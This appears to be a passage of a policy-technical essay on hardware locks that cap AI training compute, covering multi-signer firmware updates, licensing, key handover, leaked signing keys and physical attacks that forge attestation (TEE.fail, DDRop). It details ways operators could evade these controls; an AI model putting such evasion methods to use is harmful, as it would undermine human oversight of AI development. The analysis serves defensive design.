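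An update can also change who the signers are and how many must agree. This is necessary because organisations close or merge during a chip's life, but it can create a shortcut. Suppose removing the cap takes five signatures and changing the list of signers takes three. Three signers who want the cap gone could replace the two who object, and the new group of five could then remove it unanimously. The real threshold for removing the cap is the smallest number of signers who can remove it through any series of permitted changes. Changing the list should therefore take at least as many signatures as removing the cap.

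The rule also needs to cover the code that counts the signatures, because that code is itself firmware. On a chip with ordinary secure boot, Firm A's key alone may be enough to replace it with a version that requires only one signature. A supplier who advertises multi-party approval should be able to show that it applies to every piece of replaceable firmware, not only to the file that contains the rules.

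### Choosing k for Firm A's chips

A higher k makes the cap harder to remove and also harder to repair. Suppose that Firm A shares control among five signers: itself, Firm B, a regulator, a standards body and a university. Each comes to favour removing the cap at some time during the chips' working life with probability *p* = 0.2, and each decides independently. The probability that at least *k* of them favour removal is

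P(removal) = Σ C(5, *i*) *p*<sup>*i*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>5−*i*</sup>, summed from *i* = *k* to 5,

where C(5, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* signers from five. For *k* = 3 the terms are 0.0512, 0.0064 and 0.0003, which add up to about 5.8%.

Now suppose each signer independently loses its key with probability 0.1. The chips can no longer accept any update once fewer than *k* keys remain. That takes three losses under 3-of-5 but only one under 5-of-5, where the probability of at least one loss is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41%.

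| Signatures required | Signers permit removal | Chips can no longer be updated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 41% |

The probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 are invented, so only the pattern is informative. Requiring five signatures instead of three makes removal about 180 times less likely and losing the ability to update about 48 times more likely. If the cap is simple and well tested, 4-of-5 or 5-of-5 may be worth the risk. If it is complicated enough to need regular repairs, a 41% chance of never being able to make one is hard to accept. The last column also applies to signers who still have their keys but cannot or will not sign a repair, perhaps because they have shut down or a court has forbidden it.

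The 0.2 chance that a signer approves removal has to cover the chips' whole working life, because signatures accumulate. In Petrie and Aarne's procedure, a signature covers the firmware's hash and has no date. If the university approved removal in 2027 and regretted it a year later, its signature would still count in 2030. A signer with a 0.2 chance of approving in each of four years, independently, has a 59% chance of approving at least once. With five such signers, a 3-of-5 rule would permit removal with a probability of about 67%. An expiry date inside the signed file would stop old signatures from counting, provided the chip had a clock that the operator could not reset.

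Before a takeover, signers might approve a version without the cap and keep the approval unpublished, which would be hard to rule out. Petrie and Aarne point out that anyone can show a signature to prove that a party signed an update, but proving that the party did not sign one would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains its key. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests keeping each signing key inside a flexHEG module that would number everything it signed and would not sign conflicting versions, but leaves the details to further research.

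### Signers who answer to the same people

The table assumes that the five signers decide separately. If Firm A controls three of them through subsidiaries, one decision supplies three signatures. If the probability that Firm A approves removal is still 0.2, the probability of removal under 3-of-5 rises from 5.8% to 20%. Under 5-of-5 it rises about 25-fold, from 0.03% to 0.8%. If only two signers share an employer and decide together, the 3-of-5 figure still rises to about 10%.

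Governments create the same problem. Aarne and Petrie consider giving a state several votes, divided among independent representatives, but expect states to have an incentive to make their representatives vote together. Five agencies that answer to one government are closer to one signer than to five. If that government has a 0.2 probability of coming to favour removal and can instruct all five agencies, every row of the table becomes 20%.

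Signers with no formal connection may still respond to the same event. A war, a recession or a rival's breakthrough might persuade all five to remove the cap. If an event that would persuade them all has a 5% chance of happening while the chips are in use, the probability of removal is at least 5%, however many signatures the chips require. The 5-of-5 estimate is the most sensitive to this, because it multiplies five probabilities of 0.2 together as if the signers decided independently.

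The chip cannot detect any of these connections. It skips a second signature from the same party, but it identifies parties only by their entries on its list, which do not show who owns or employs them. If Firm A buys the company behind another key, the list stays the same but the number of independent signers falls by one. The person judging the lock should therefore find out who appoints, pays and can instruct each signer, and check again after every merger or change of government.

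A party that controls enough signatures can also veto an update. Aarne and Petrie put the number needed at *n* − *k*, but it is *n* − *k* + 1. Under 3-of-5, a veto takes three signatures, because if only two are withheld, the other three can still approve the update. A signer who wants to protect the cap needs a veto over loosening it. Under 5-of-5 every signer has that veto, but any of them could also use it to block a repair.

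### Making operators install an update

Signers can approve a repair, but Firm B still has to install it. If an update closed a loophole that Firm B was using, Firm B would have good reason not to install it. Petrie and Aarne think voluntary updates are enough when the chips are used only to prove past activity, because attestation identifies the version. For a rule that operators must obey, they propose combining updates with operating licences.

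Each licence would specify a minimum firmware version. The chip would stop if it had run too long without a new licence, or if the latest licence required a newer version than its own. Suppose version 12 has a fault in its operation counter and version 14 fixes it. The next licence sets 14 as the minimum, and Firm B must install it to keep its chips running. Neither the licence nor the update needs an internet connection. A secure site could receive both through a data diode, a link that carries data only inward, so nothing can leak out through it.

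Firm B could go on using the faulty version until its licence expires, which could take up to three months with a three-month licence. Shorter licences would speed up repairs but give operators more work and more chances of an interruption. If a chip measures its allowance in clock cycles, an operator could also leave it idle and save up running time under the old rules. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to reduce this risk.

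The same mechanism can force operators to accept the removal of a lock. If Firm A's new managers control both the firmware and the licences, they can issue version 15 without the cap and name it as the minimum version. Firm B would then have to install it even if it had promised its customers to keep the cap. Giving a regulator the licence key would not stop Firm A's managers if they had also removed the licence check from version 15. The firmware signers can therefore overrule the licence issuer unless the circuit itself requires a licence.

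Aarne and Petrie describe a related scheme in which each firmware version expires, for example after three months. All signers must approve a new version, but a smaller group, such as a majority, can extend the current one. This suits a safety cap well, because loosening the cap would need all five signers (0.03% in the table), while three could keep the chips running as they are. However, a majority might secretly extend an old version after all the signers had agreed on a stricter one, and chips in a hidden data centre could not detect that the stricter version existed. Attestation would expose this on chips that an outsider could reach, but an operator could claim to have lost the others in transit.

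### A rule that nobody can change

Firm A could avoid the problem of signers by building the cap into the circuit. No buyer, employee or government could then remove it from existing chips with a signature, but no one could correct it either. If the counter missed operations in a number format that became popular two years later, all 10,000 chips would undercount for as long as they were in use. If it counted some operations twice, it would stop lawful work early, and the only remedy would be new chips. The cap's limit would also go out of date. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after five years a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would achieve what once took 3.2 × 10<sup>27</sup>.

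Petrie and Aarne discuss a milder version, a minimal set of rules that would partly slow the chip and that no update could revoke. They find it difficult to choose how strict the rules should be, because a strict minimum would leave the signers little to decide and a weak one would be almost the same as having none. Their main objection is that nobody could patch a security flaw in the rules without the users' cooperation.

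Other parts of the flexHEG proposal use an unchangeable baseline to protect operators from the signers. If a chip's licence or firmware expired, the chip would fall back to this baseline instead of shutting down, and small groups of chips with a slow connection to the outside could still run anything. Petrie and colleagues compare the baseline to a bill of rights, and accept that nobody could reliably fix a loophole in it later. Such a loophole would be serious because an operator can switch to the baseline at any time by letting the licence lapse. If a flaw in the test for a small group let many such groups work together, the operator could ignore every stricter rule the signers had approved.

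Some designs fix only part of the rule. In *Resourced Authority*, a licence grants an allowance β and the chip enforces a maximum Γ, so β ≤ Γ whatever the licence specifies. The signers can change the allowance from month to month, but a successor with their key cannot exceed the maximum. This works only if the successor cannot also reprogram Γ, and the paper puts Γ in a programmable layer. For Firm A, a fixed maximum of 10<sup>27</sup> operations with an adjustable allowance beneath it would limit what new managers could allow. The maximum can be a much simpler rule than the allowance, which leaves less room for mistakes.

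Another option is to make a rule unchangeable for a limited time. Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments, under which an operator commits its chips to certain rules for a fixed period and cannot revoke them early. If Firm B made a three-year commitment and changed owners after one year, the new owner would inherit the remaining two. If commitments were normally renewed well before they ended, a missed renewal would give other parties notice of any plan to withdraw. A flaw in the rules might still go uncorrected, but for at most three years.

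### Fixed rules, flexible rules and the power to restrict

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), the memo that made the original case for flexible rules, called for decision-makers to be able to change the rules "without retooling the hardware". The signers could then adapt the rules to new risks, fix mistakes, and relax a limit once they knew more. A company or state may agree more readily to a rule it can renegotiate.

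The case for fixed rules is that each of these benefits depends on the signers still wanting a safe outcome after a takeover or an election. A fixed rule does not depend on anyone's continued goodwill, and an outsider can examine it once instead of watching the signers for years.

Operators have a different reason to want fixed rules: signers might impose new restrictions. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the rules could very cheaply exert great power over how people use the chips. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a voting majority that slows a type of chip or model used mainly by one state, either over a political disagreement or to force that state to share its technology. They expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason.

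A veto protects a state from new restrictions, but it also lets the signer least worried about the risk hold up a new rule. It becomes more dangerous if one party finds a secret way round the lock, because that party could refuse to sign the repair and remain the only one not bound by the rules. If firmware versions expire and can be renewed only by unanimous consent, a single refusal could also shut down everyone else's chips. A successor at Firm A who could not remove the cap alone might still threaten to let the chips stop unless the other signers agreed to weaken it. Allowing a majority to extend the current version removes most of this leverage.

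Another way to limit the signers' power is a one-way rule. Aarne and Petrie describe a ratchet under which rules can only become more permissive, so operators need not fear new restrictions. Making updates voluntary has much the same effect, because operators will install only the ones that benefit them. This might suit chips that start under very strict rules, but it would not protect a safety cap, because a successor could still loosen it. Protecting the cap would require the opposite ratchet, which would let the cap fall but never rise. Fuses could record each reduction permanently, but a circuit would have to enforce the recorded value, since replaceable firmware could ignore it. Operators would then again face the risk of new restrictions.

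Licences raise the same conflict. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running, so no single state could disable it. This protects operators from abuse, but a chip then stops only if every state refuses to license it. If there were five possible issuers, each independently willing to license a dangerous operator with probability 0.2, the operator would have about a 67% chance of finding at least one.

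## Handing over keys, records and services

The cap on Firm A's chips can fail even if every signer wants to keep it. A buyer of Firm A might receive a signing key that a former engineer has already copied, or might close a licensing service without realising that the chips depend on it.

### The handover in order

A handover that guards against such losses has six steps. The inventory comes first because the other steps depend on it, and the test comes last because any earlier change could have broken the signature check.

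1. List every key, every copy and everyone who can use it. A chip company may have separate keys for start-up firmware, later updates, licences and factory debugging. Caliptra chips, for example, store the hash of a secret that unlocks debugging during manufacture, according to CHIPS Alliance. Any key missing from the list stays with whoever had it before.
2. Move the signing keys to the new owner's vault in front of witnesses. The vault is a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs files without revealing its key. In this key ceremony, the old module encrypts the key so that only the new module can read it. The new module signs a sample file, and the witnesses check the signature against the public key in the chips. They then watch staff destroy the old copies, and sign a log. Copying a key leaves no mark on the original, so the log is the main evidence of how many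 copies exist.
3. Replace test keys, which developers use to try out firmware and often share widely. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)*, part of the documentation for an open-source root-of-trust chip, puts the key for testing and repair in one slot and the production keys in three others.
4. Revoke departed staff. This means cancelling their accounts and smart cards and removing them from any k-of-n list. If someone could have copied the key itself, cancelling the account is not enough and the chips need a new key.
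5. Transfer the build records: the source code, the versions of the compiler and libraries, and the settings. The new team rebuilds the current release and checks that it matches the signed file bit for bit, apart from the signature. Otherwise nobody can confirm that the source code is what the chips are running, and the next repair might drop the cap by accident.
6. Try to install an unsigned image on a production chip and confirm that the chip refuses it. The team should repeat the test with an image signed by a test key, one signed by a revoked key, and one below the rollback minimum. Development chips are no substitute, because they may accept images that a production chip would refuse.

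Parts of this procedure are established practice in the PC industry. *Windows 8.1 Secure Boot Key Creation and Management Guidance*, by Manan and van der Hoeven, advised manufacturers on creating, storing and retrieving keys. Microsoft's *Secure Boot* page links to an example that uses a hardware security module, and to guidance on confirming that a machine checks the signatures on add-in cards' firmware.

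Witnesses can confirm that staff destroyed the copies they brought to the ceremony, but they can't rule out an earlier copy. Where the chip allows it, the buyer should therefore generate a new key inside its own module. The chips receive one last instruction signed with the old key, telling them to trust the new key, and then stop accepting the old one. For the most valuable key, OpenTitan suggests an offline module that several people must unlock together.

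### Test keys in finished products

Replacing test keys needs its own step in a handover, because manufacturers shipped them in finished products for twelve years. *PKfail* (2024), a report by the firmware security company Binarly, concerns the Platform Key, the master key for secure boot on PCs and servers. Whoever has the private half can change a machine's lists of trusted and forbidden software. American Megatrends International (AMI), which supplies firmware to many manufacturers, generated test Platform Keys and expected the manufacturers to replace them. Many did not, even though the certificates were labeled "DO NOT TRUST".

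Binarly found almost 900 affected products. The earliest affected firmware came out in May 2012 and the latest in June 2024. More than 10% of the firmware images in Binarly's collection had an untrusted key, as did 8% of those from the previous four years. There were 22 such keys, and Binarly found the private half of one in a public leak.

That key was in firmware source code that someone, probably an employee of a contract manufacturer, had published on GitHub. Only a four-character password protected the file. *PKfail* (Matrosov and Pagani) dates the publication to 18 January 2023. The Internet Archive saved a copy in April, and AMI used copyright notices to remove the last GitHub copies on 6 June. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) counts 364 products with the leaked key. Manufacturers were still releasing firmware with the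 key in June 2024, a year after the takedown.

An attacker needed the leaked key, which was easy to obtain, and access to an affected machine. The victim lost control over which software the machine would start. An operator such as Firm B always has access to its own machines, so a leaked master key would let it replace any limit that depended on secure boot. The other 21 keys are a less immediate danger, but AMI shared its test keys with business partners, so nobody knows how many people have them.

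Owners can repair the fault, because a Platform Key is replaceable. CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024), an advisory from a US centre that coordinates security disclosures, points to a tool for replacing it. Some owners will get no help from the manufacturer, because Intel replied that it no longer supported its listed products. According to the advisory, the label had no effect because no automatic check stops a manufacturer from shipping a key marked as untrusted. A public vulnerability record had described the same problem in 2016.

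Binarly also set up a free service to check uploaded firmware. In *PKfail Two Months Later*, Pagani (2024) reported untrusted keys in 791 of the first 10,095 images (7.8%, not the 8.5% given in the article). The affected equipment included medical devices, cash machines and voting machines. By October 2025 the count was 1,380 of 13,125, so about 19% of the later uploads were affected. People who suspect a problem are more likely to upload, so these shares are weak evidence about the whole market. However, Matrosov and Pagani detected almost no newly released firmware with the fault in 2025, which suggests that publicity was more effective than the label.

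Supermicro signed start-up code for the management controllers of some servers with a test key labelled "DO NOT TRUST". It rejected Binarly's report about this, saying that the key had not leaked and was as well protected as a production key. Matrosov and Pagani agree that it had not leaked but dispute that it was equally secure, and they still found it in Supermicro's latest firmware in May 2025. The buyer of a chip company should therefore ask where each key was generated and who has had access to it, whatever its label.

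A supposedly secret key can also be public from the start. Google researchers found that AMD processors from the Zen 1 generation to at least Zen 4 used an example key printed in a NIST publication to check updates to their microcode, which controls how they carry out instructions. Anyone with privileged access to such a processor could forge an update that it would accept. AMD released new microcode in response.

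### When the leaked key is fixed in fuses

Intel's Boot Guard checks a computer's firmware before the Platform Key comes into use. Its starting point is a key hash in the fuses. Matrosov and Pagani describe three leaks of Boot Guard private keys:

| Leak | How the keys became public | Boot Guard keys | What they affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC/FC, 2022 | A GitHub user published 6 GB of firmware files | 5 | 47 products, counting one other leaked key |
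| MSI, 2023 | A ransomware group released 1.5 TB of stolen files | 4 | 116 devices |
| Clevo, 2025 | Clevo left the keys in a firmware update package | 2 | 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices |

The files stolen from MSI, a computer manufacturer, also contained 27 keys for signing firmware images. Those keys affected 57 products, and another stolen key affected 14 devices from several manufacturers.

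Binarly then searched firmware released between 2020 and 2025 for the leaked Boot Guard keys. The share of firmware with these keys peaked around 2023, but they still appeared in new releases in 2025, even without counting the Clevo leak. After a leak, a manufacturer has to keep signing fixes for its older machines with a key that attackers also have, because those machines accept only firmware that traces back to the fused hash.

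CERT/CC's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025) says an attacker would need the leaked key and write access to the memory that stores the firmware, through either physical access or a privileged update. The malicious firmware would then run at the earliest stage of start-up and be hard to detect. Clevo had reportedly withdrawn the package by October 2025 but had announced no public remedy.

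If Firm A fixes its public key in fuses, no later owner can substitute another key and use it to sign firmware without the cap. But Firm A can't replace the key either, so if the matching private key leaks, Firm B can sign such firmware itself, and all 10,000 chips will accept it for as long as they work. Firm A could release a repair, but neither that nor rollback protection would make the chips reject Firm B's version.

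Keeping the fused key offline and signing firmware with separate working keys reduces this risk, because Firm A can replace a working key that leaks. Firm A could also store hashes of several keys in the fuses and burn another fuse to cancel any key that leaked. But the chips would accept every key that had not been cancelled, so each spare would need the same protection as the key in use and would have to be handed over too.

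Another choice is how many chips should share a key. Matrosov and Pagani found only 7 different Platform Keys in Acer's firmware from 2021 to 2025, but 178 in Lenovo's. Fewer keys are easier to protect, but each leak affects more machines. Suppose each key has a 1% chance of leaking. If Firm A uses one key for all 10,000 chips, it has a 1% chance of losing the cap on all of them. If it uses ten keys for 1,000 chips each, and leaks are independent, it has a 9.6% chance of losing the cap on at least 1,000. The expected loss is 100 chips either way. Ten keys are better for a cap on very large training runs, because 1,000 uncapped chips would take ten times as long as 10,000 to complete the same run.

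### Selling a chip without losing the lock

CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* argues that burning a customer's key into fuses ties a server to one owner, so companies scrap equipment that others could use. Open root-of-trust designs therefore let the owner's key change. The owner here is the firmware owner, which IBM's *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* (2018) defines as whoever controls what may run on a device. This is not necessarily the company that bought the device or has it in its building.

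OpenTitan's draft protocol transfers a chip as follows:

1. The seller signs an unlock command. It can open the chip to any new owner or only to a buyer whose public key it names.
2. The buyer writes its own public keys and settings to a spare area of memory, signs them, and loads its firmware.
3. The chip tries to start the buyer's firmware. If it finds no valid firmware there, it goes back to the seller's.
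4. If the start succeeds, the buyer signs an activation command. The chip then replaces the seller's keys and locks itself to the buyer.

Each command includes a random number that the chip changes after every successful unlock or activation, so nobody can reuse an old command. The trial start prevents a mistake in the new keys from disabling the chip.

After activation, the seller can no longer sign firmware for the chip. If Firm B had added a stricter cap in its own firmware, a buyer could leave it out. But OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes a separate layer of start-up code that the manufacturer signs and that stays in place when the owner changes. Likewise, a cap in the manufacturer's layer of Firm A's chips could survive any number of resales, although Firm A's successors could still change it.

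A first owner that wants to keep some control has to arrange it before the sale. It can name the buyer, as in step 1, but cannot control the buyer's later sales. It may also be able to tie the approved keys to particular fuse settings, a restriction that a later transfer cannot revoke. This limits which chips will accept the keys but does not limit what the firmware does. The manufacturer can also produce a version with a single permanent owner.

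An owner can also limit its unlock key so that a thief cannot use it to give the chip to someone else. This protects against theft more than against a takeover, because a successor who also had the main owner key could presumably sign new settings that removed the limit.

Caliptra lets a chip change owners without the seller and buyer dealing with each other. CHIPS Alliance bases this approach on a specification that NVIDIA engineers wrote for the Open Compute Project. The seller uses its locking key to return the chip to a default state, in which the chip relies on the manufacturer's keys if the manufacturer signs its firmware. The next party to install a key becomes the owner. This is convenient for a company with thousands of servers, but the seller cannot choose the next owner, and someone who intercepted the chips in transit could claim them first. The specification relies on attestation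 and recovery procedures to address this.

Under this specification, an owner can also leave the chip locked while someone else uses it. In a lease, Firm B could keep the locking key and let its tenant hold the key that approves firmware, though the specification describes this arrangement as still under discussion. The manufacturer can use its own key to clear the owner's keys during repairs. The manufacturer may let owners switch this power off, but it does not have to. An owner who switches it off and then loses the locking key may be left with a chip that nobody can unlock.

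Even a correctly conducted sale could undo a lock, because under the specification the current owner sets the minimum firmware version, and a change of ownership resets it to the manufacturer's baseline. Suppose Firm A's baseline is version 7, the cap first appeared in version 8, and Firm B raised its own minimum to 8. After a resale, the chips would again accept version 7, which lacks the cap. Firm A can prevent this by raising the baseline to 8 in fuses that no transfer resets.

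### Certificates and services that expire

Some locks also need someone to keep renewing a certificate or running a server. Microsoft's secure-boot certificates are a large example. Every Windows PC since Windows 8 has carried the same set, issued in 2011. Microsoft (2025) lists when they expire:

| Certificate approves | Expiry date |
|---|---|
| Changes to the lists of trusted and forbidden software | 24 June 2026 |
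| Other companies' start-up programs and add-in card firmware | 27 June 2026 |
| The Windows start-up program | 19 October 2026 |

After the certificates expire, a PC without the replacements still starts and receives ordinary Windows updates, according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026). But it can't receive new protections for the start-up process, including fixes for newly discovered flaws and additions to the list of forbidden software. Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) calls this a "degraded security state".

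Most PCs were due to receive the new certificates automatically, but some also need a firmware update from the manufacturer, which may offer one only for models it still supports. If the manufacturer has closed, owners of those PCs could be unable to get the update. If an AI chip worked the same way, its cap would stay in force after the certificate expired, but nobody could fix a flaw in it.

An expiry date restricts a chip only if the chip checks it. The certificate for the leaked PKfail key expired in November 2021, but manufacturers kept using it until 2024. Matrosov and Pagani examined 21,610 firmware images containing a certificate for one of Intel's security modules and found that over 67% of the certificates had expired. They did not consider this a security problem, but it suggests that firmware makers take little notice of such dates.

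Intel's retired attestation service is a closer parallel to a licensing server. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) isolate part of a program so that even the computer's operator cannot read it. Under the older of two attestation methods, outsiders used an Intel service to check a processor's signed statements. Intel's *End of Life Announcement* set the closing date as 2 April 2025 and noted that developers' access had been limited since September 2024. Intel's *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID* confirms that Intel closed every version of the service on that date. Intel did so for commercial reasons, as many of the processors had passed the end of their support period and newer ones used only the newer method.

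The closure did not disable the processors, but customers who would send data only after a successful check could no longer get one from that service. Any system that depended on it had to move to another method or stop. The newer method depends less on Intel. Customers can use it to build their own checking service, according to Intel's *Attestation Services*, and Intel said in 2022 that data-centre customers preferred this because it gave them more control. They still need to keep up with Intel's changes. Scott_R_Intel announced in *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3* that Intel would retire two old versions of a related service on 30 April 2026, six months later than planned.

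Before Firm A is sold, the buyer should list every outside service that the lock uses, who pays for it, and what the chips do if the service stops responding. A regulator that relies on attestation should also keep its own copy of the software and reference hashes it needs to check the chips.

### If the licensor closes

Suppose each of Firm A's chips gets its cap from a three-month licence, and the licensor closes. If the chips fail closed, they stop when their licences expire. With renewal dates spread evenly, about 110 chips would stop each day, and all 10,000 would stop within three months. If the chips fail open, all 10,000 would lose the cap over the same period but keep running. A third design would keep the last cap in force indefinitely.

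| When a licence runs out | If the licensor has closed | If Firm B blocks new licences |
|---|---|---|
| The chip stops | Firm B loses all its chips | Firm B loses all its chips |
| The chip runs without a cap | Every chip loses the cap | Firm B escapes the cap |
| The chip keeps the last cap | The cap stays, but nobody can adjust it | Firm B avoids any stricter cap |

A chip can't distinguish a bankrupt licensor from a cable the operator has unplugged, because no licence arrives in either case. If the chips fail open, Firm B can remove the cap without a key, skill or money, just by refusing licences for three months. Microsoft could reasonably let PCs keep running after their certificates expired, because secure boot mainly protects the PC's owner, who has little reason to want it to fail. A training cap restrains the operator, so it would be nearly voluntary if the chips failed open.

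However, failing closed would deprive Firm B of the use of $300 million of equipment, at an assumed $30,000 per chip, through no fault of its own. A liquidator might sell the licence key to someone who then charged Firm B as much as it would pay to keep running. Even an honest operator facing a shutdown would have a strong reason to look for a way round the lock, and a court might sympathise.

This has already happened to customers of a much smaller product, Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. Playing them on a Windows PC requires SGX, an Intel processor feature that enforces the film studios' copy protection. CyberLink, which makes playback software, explains in *Why can't I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies* that Intel removed SGX from its 11th-generation and later processors, and that new drivers can remove support from older ones. Legally bought discs then stopped playing on those machines. CyberLink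 advised people with older PCs to check that an update would keep SGX before installing it. An operator whose AI chips might stop working after an update would be just as cautious, and might put off security fixes as a result.

Keeping the last cap avoids both a shutdown and an uncapped chip. It may be the best choice if the cap is simple and unlikely to need tightening. But Firm B could keep the current cap whenever it expected a stricter one, and nobody could use the licence to stop a dangerous operator.

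If the licence has to work as an off-switch, failing closed is the better choice, provided the licensor prepares for its own closure. The licensor could leave its signing key with a second organisation, but that organisation could then issue any licence it liked. It would be safer to leave the organisation a stock of licences already signed at the current cap. Four years of three-month licences for 10,000 chips come to 160,000 small files. The second organisation could release them every three months and withhold them from an operator that broke the rules, but it could not raise the cap. If Firm B stole the whole stock, it could run its chips for four years, still under the cap.

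Licences signed in advance can't require a firmware repair that someone writes later. They would give Firm B and its regulator time to appoint a new licensor, but the chips would accept that licensor's key only if Firm A's firmware already listed it or someone could still sign an update to add it.

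## Testing the lock against someone who holds the device

Firm B has no signing key, so it cannot approve firmware that lacks the training cap. But it has 10,000 chips in its own building. It can open a chip, disturb its power supply or attach equipment to the parts around it, and it has enough chips to ruin a few while learning how. If Firm B sells the chips, the next owner can try again, using whatever researchers have published since.

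### Hidden and open attacks

How strong the lock has to be depends on the operator. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, the operator might try something easy, such as reinstalling old firmware, but would not attack the hardware. A covertly adversarial operator would attack the hardware if it were unlikely to be caught. An openly adversarial operator does not care about being caught, perhaps because it is a state that has left an agreement or a smuggler beyond the reach of any court.

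The same chips can move from one setting to another. Firm B may begin as a careful company with a reputation to protect, pass to owners who would cheat in secret, and later resell the chips to buyers in a country that admits no inspectors. CNAS warns that chip makers do not usually design commercial security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware, so a lock that was good enough for the careful company may fail against those buyers.

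*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verifying AI agreements, explains that the need for secrecy weakens an attacker, because a covert attacker is caught if it fails to stay hidden even once, while an open one can try any method as often as it likes. The essay uses a deterrence rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, under which cheating is not worthwhile when *pC* > *G*, where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the loss from being caught and *G* the gain from cheating. Suppose that escaping the cap is worth $100 million to Firm B and that getting caught would lose it all its chips, worth $300 million. Inspectors then need a better than one-in-three chance of catching it. An open attacker has already accepted the consequences of being caught, so only the strength of the lock can stop it.

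### The Xbox One

Microsoft's Xbox One console, on sale from 2013, had one of the longest-lasting locks on any consumer device. Attackers broke the locks on other consoles of the same period while the Xbox One remained secure. Like the chips described earlier, it has secure boot with a root of trust in the silicon. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* describes several other defences, including isolated memory and random delays that made attacks hard to time.

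In early 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented what TechSpot calls the first public, reproducible breach of the Xbox One's hardware defences. He needed possession of the console and custom equipment to observe it. The attack disturbed the power supply at two moments during start-up. Each disturbance worked about 1% of the time, so both worked in about one of every 10,000 attempts, and finding reliable settings took millions of attempts. The attack gave him control over all the console's software and let him decrypt its firmware. According to Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026), Gaasedelen says nobody can patch the fault because it is in the silicon. The attack reportedly works only on the original model, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes it as impractical for widespread use.

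Twelve years would be more than enough for an AI lock because, by the estimate cited earlier, a generation of AI chips stops being useful for frontier development within about four years of the next generation's launch. The Xbox One shows that a mass-produced lock can, in the best case, last longer than an AI lock would need to.

The Xbox One's lock went twelve years before its first public break, but this is weak evidence that an AI lock would last as long. Someone may have broken it earlier and kept quiet. The console was also an exception among its contemporaries, so we should expect a typical lock to do worse. The biggest difference is the reward for breaking the lock. An Xbox One cost $499 at launch, about a sixtieth of the $30,000 assumed for one of Firm A's chips. If Firm B spent $3 million on research into the lock, that would add only $300 per chip across 10,000 chips, or 1% of the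 price.

Breaking one device can also make the others easier to break. An attacker who has decrypted the firmware can search it for mistakes to exploit with software alone, which costs almost nothing to copy. The attack did not affect Microsoft's later models, but the original consoles will always be vulnerable to it.

### Attacks on server processors

Many proposals for AI locks rely on attestation, and researchers have recently broken the attestation of the main server processors. These processors have a protected mode that encrypts a program's memory so that even the computer's operator cannot read or change it. Intel's versions are SGX, described earlier, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs its own operating system). AMD's is SEV-SNP.

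An AI chip's attestation depends partly on the processor beside it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a process in which an outsider checks reports from both the NVIDIA chip and the processor, and the chip releases its encryption keys only if both pass. The H100's protected mode covered only one chip at a time, which Ansari considered its main limitation. On Blackwell, the mode also covers several connected chips. That makes it more useful for checking large training runs, but also makes a weakness in the processor more serious.

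In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe an attack they disclosed in October 2025. The attacker needs control of the server's operating system and physical access to install a small board between the processor and its memory. An earlier study had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) quotes a description of the method as a "three-minute attack".

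The researchers extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server, which let them sign false statements about any software on any machine. They also ran AI workloads without protection and still passed the attestation check by presenting a different computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own. On AMD's newest processors, they extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine.

This would undermine a regulator's evidence about Firm A's cap, though the cap itself would remain because the AI chip's own firmware enforces it. Firm B could submit a genuine report from one compliant chip while training the model on a different chip, perhaps one with altered firmware. The regulator could not tell from the report which chip trained the model.

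The weakness exists because the processors are designed to encrypt identical data at the same memory address the same way each time, which lets an observer recognise repeated values. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel's older protected mode for personal computers resisted such attacks because its encryption varied with every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up this variation to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Intel has indicated that an update can't correct the encryption on existing processors.

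A second team built a cheaper device in 2025 for an attack called Battering RAM. SecurityWeek reported that it worked only with DDR4, an older type of memory, but that the researchers expected a more advanced device to work with its successor, DDR5. *DDRop*, by De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), describes a September 2026 attack that did work with DDR5, and several of the Battering RAM researchers took part in it. The new board makes selected writes to memory disappear, so the processor goes on using old data as if it were current. Someone has to visit the server once, for a few minutes, to install the board, and the rest of the attack is done in software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the team is publishing the board designs and the attack code, so other attackers can skip most of the research.

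| Attack | Cost of equipment | What the attacker gained | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | $50 | Access to protected memory on servers with DDR4 | An optional Intel mode helps on newer processors; AMD planned none |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and secrets from AMD's protected mode | None for existing processors |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts | Control of protected memory and forged attestation on Intel TDX; interference with AMD's protected mode | A stronger Intel mode blocks some effects, but not the forged attestation |

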